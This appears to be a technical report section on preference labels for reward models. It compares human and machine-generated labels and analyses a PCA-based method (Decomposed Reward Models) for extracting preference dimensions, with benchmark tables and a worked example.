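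Checking only a sample of the ratings could reduce the work of quality control. With about 36,900 videos and five dimensions, checking every rating would require about 184,500 judgements, while checking 1% of the videos on one dimension would require about 370.

### Human and model-generated labels

Language models can label far more data than most developers could pay people to label. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 answers rated by people, while UltraFeedback has 240,000 rated by GPT models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give three reasons for caution about UltraFeedback: the quality of machine labels may change when the labelling models change, reward models can inherit the labelling models' biases, and Gemma 2B gave better results when trained on HelpSteer2.

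Their results support the last point only for the smaller base model. In the RewardBench results given earlier, the attribute model based on the larger one, Mistral 7B, scored about 10 points higher with UltraFeedback. Its size may have helped it use the extra data despite the noise, but two base models are too few to establish that.

Human labels vary in quality too. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reward models based on Llama-3-70B scored above 80% on RewardBench's difficult chat category after training on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% after training on HelpSteer, Open Assistant or the Anthropic comparisons. People labelled all four datasets, but some contain ratings and others comparisons or rankings, so the form of the labels may also have contributed to the difference.

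Machine labels are least reliable when the labelling model cannot detect the relevant differences. *TASTE* tested nine existing models, and none agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time on average. HPSv2.1, one of the nine, was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of images and reached 54.3%. The six general vision-language models also depended heavily on position. When the two images were swapped, they chose the same position, and therefore the other image, in 44% to 87% of pairs. *MM-RLHF* (2025) used human annotators for detailed comparisons of answers about images and other media because GPT-4o did significantly worse than human experts.

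Developers can also combine human and automatic labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a dataset in which people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. It attributes most of the performance gains to the small verified part. The same approach could work for dimension labels, with human effort focused on the dimensions and pairs where models make the most mistakes.

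### Extracting dimensions from overall labels

A cheaper alternative would be to discover the dimensions in overall labels that already exist. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, propose Decomposed Reward Models for this purpose. They took 550,000 overall comparisons and computed the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair:

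$$z_i = h(x_i, y_i^c) - h(x_i, y_i^r)$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes the weights of a linear head. Gemma 2B represents each input with 2,048 numbers, so it yields 2,048 heads, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama yields 4,096. The method finds the directions without regression on attribute ratings or a ranking loss.

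The overall labels can affect the directions PCA finds only through the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, which PCA subtracts. The rest of the calculation uses the products $z_i z_i^\top$, which stay the same if the two answers swap places. Luo and colleagues derive a link between PCA and the Bradley-Terry loss, but they also assume that the average difference is zero. Under that assumption, no linear head can have an average loss below 0.693, the loss from guessing. The directions therefore mainly describe how answers differ, and something else has to determine which differences people value.

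In the main experiments, part of that information comes from the backbones, which were already trained reward models. The rest comes from a few labelled pairs for each new purpose. The system measures every head's Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs and gives head $i$ the weight

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

A head with a loss of 0.3 gets 1.8 times the weight of a head with a loss of 0.9. Luo and colleagues used 15 adaptation pairs per category in RewardBench and 5 per category in RPR, a second benchmark that tests preferences such as humour and scientific rigour. The table compares 100 PCA heads with 100 random heads that received the same pairs, and with a single trained head that received none. For the random heads, it shows the better of two versions.

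| Backbone and benchmark | Single head | Random heads | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 2B, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama 8B, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

PCA heads did best in every row. With Gemma 2B, however, random heads achieved about two thirds of the PCA heads' gain on both benchmarks. Much of the improvement for that model came from having many heads and a few labels for choosing among them.

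The method also worked with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, Gemma-2-9B, as its backbone. Accuracy rose from 75.9% with the single trained head to 83.0% on RewardBench, and from 74.6% to 79.6% on RPR. The paper's text reports these gains as 7.8% and 26%, but those figures match the gains over random heads in its table.

Identifying what each head measures is harder than using the heads. Among the first 100 heads with Gemma 2B, head 9 had the highest accuracy on humour (96.4%) and tied for the highest on user-friendliness (79.8%), while head 12 was best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Head 9's humour score does not show that it measures humour, since it may respond to an informal tone that helps on both the humour and user-friendliness tests. Luo and colleagues did not examine each head by hand to identify what it represents.

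PCA's directions must be at right angles, which adds to the difficulty because the qualities people care about are often correlated. Suppose the representation has one feature for correctness and another for clarity. The two answers in each pair differ by either 1 or −1 on each feature, and the two differences match in 90% of pairs. PCA's first direction is then the sum of the two features, which accounts for 90% of the variation, and its second is correctness minus clarity, so neither direction matches an original feature. A developer might call the sum "general quality", but the head for the second direction rewards answers for being correct and unclear.

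PCA also does not determine the sign of each direction, so labelled pairs are needed to determine whether a head rewards brevity or length, for example. A direction with a lot of variation may have little to do with quality. To check a proposed name for a direction, a developer would need dimension labels on isolated pairs like those in ReWorld.
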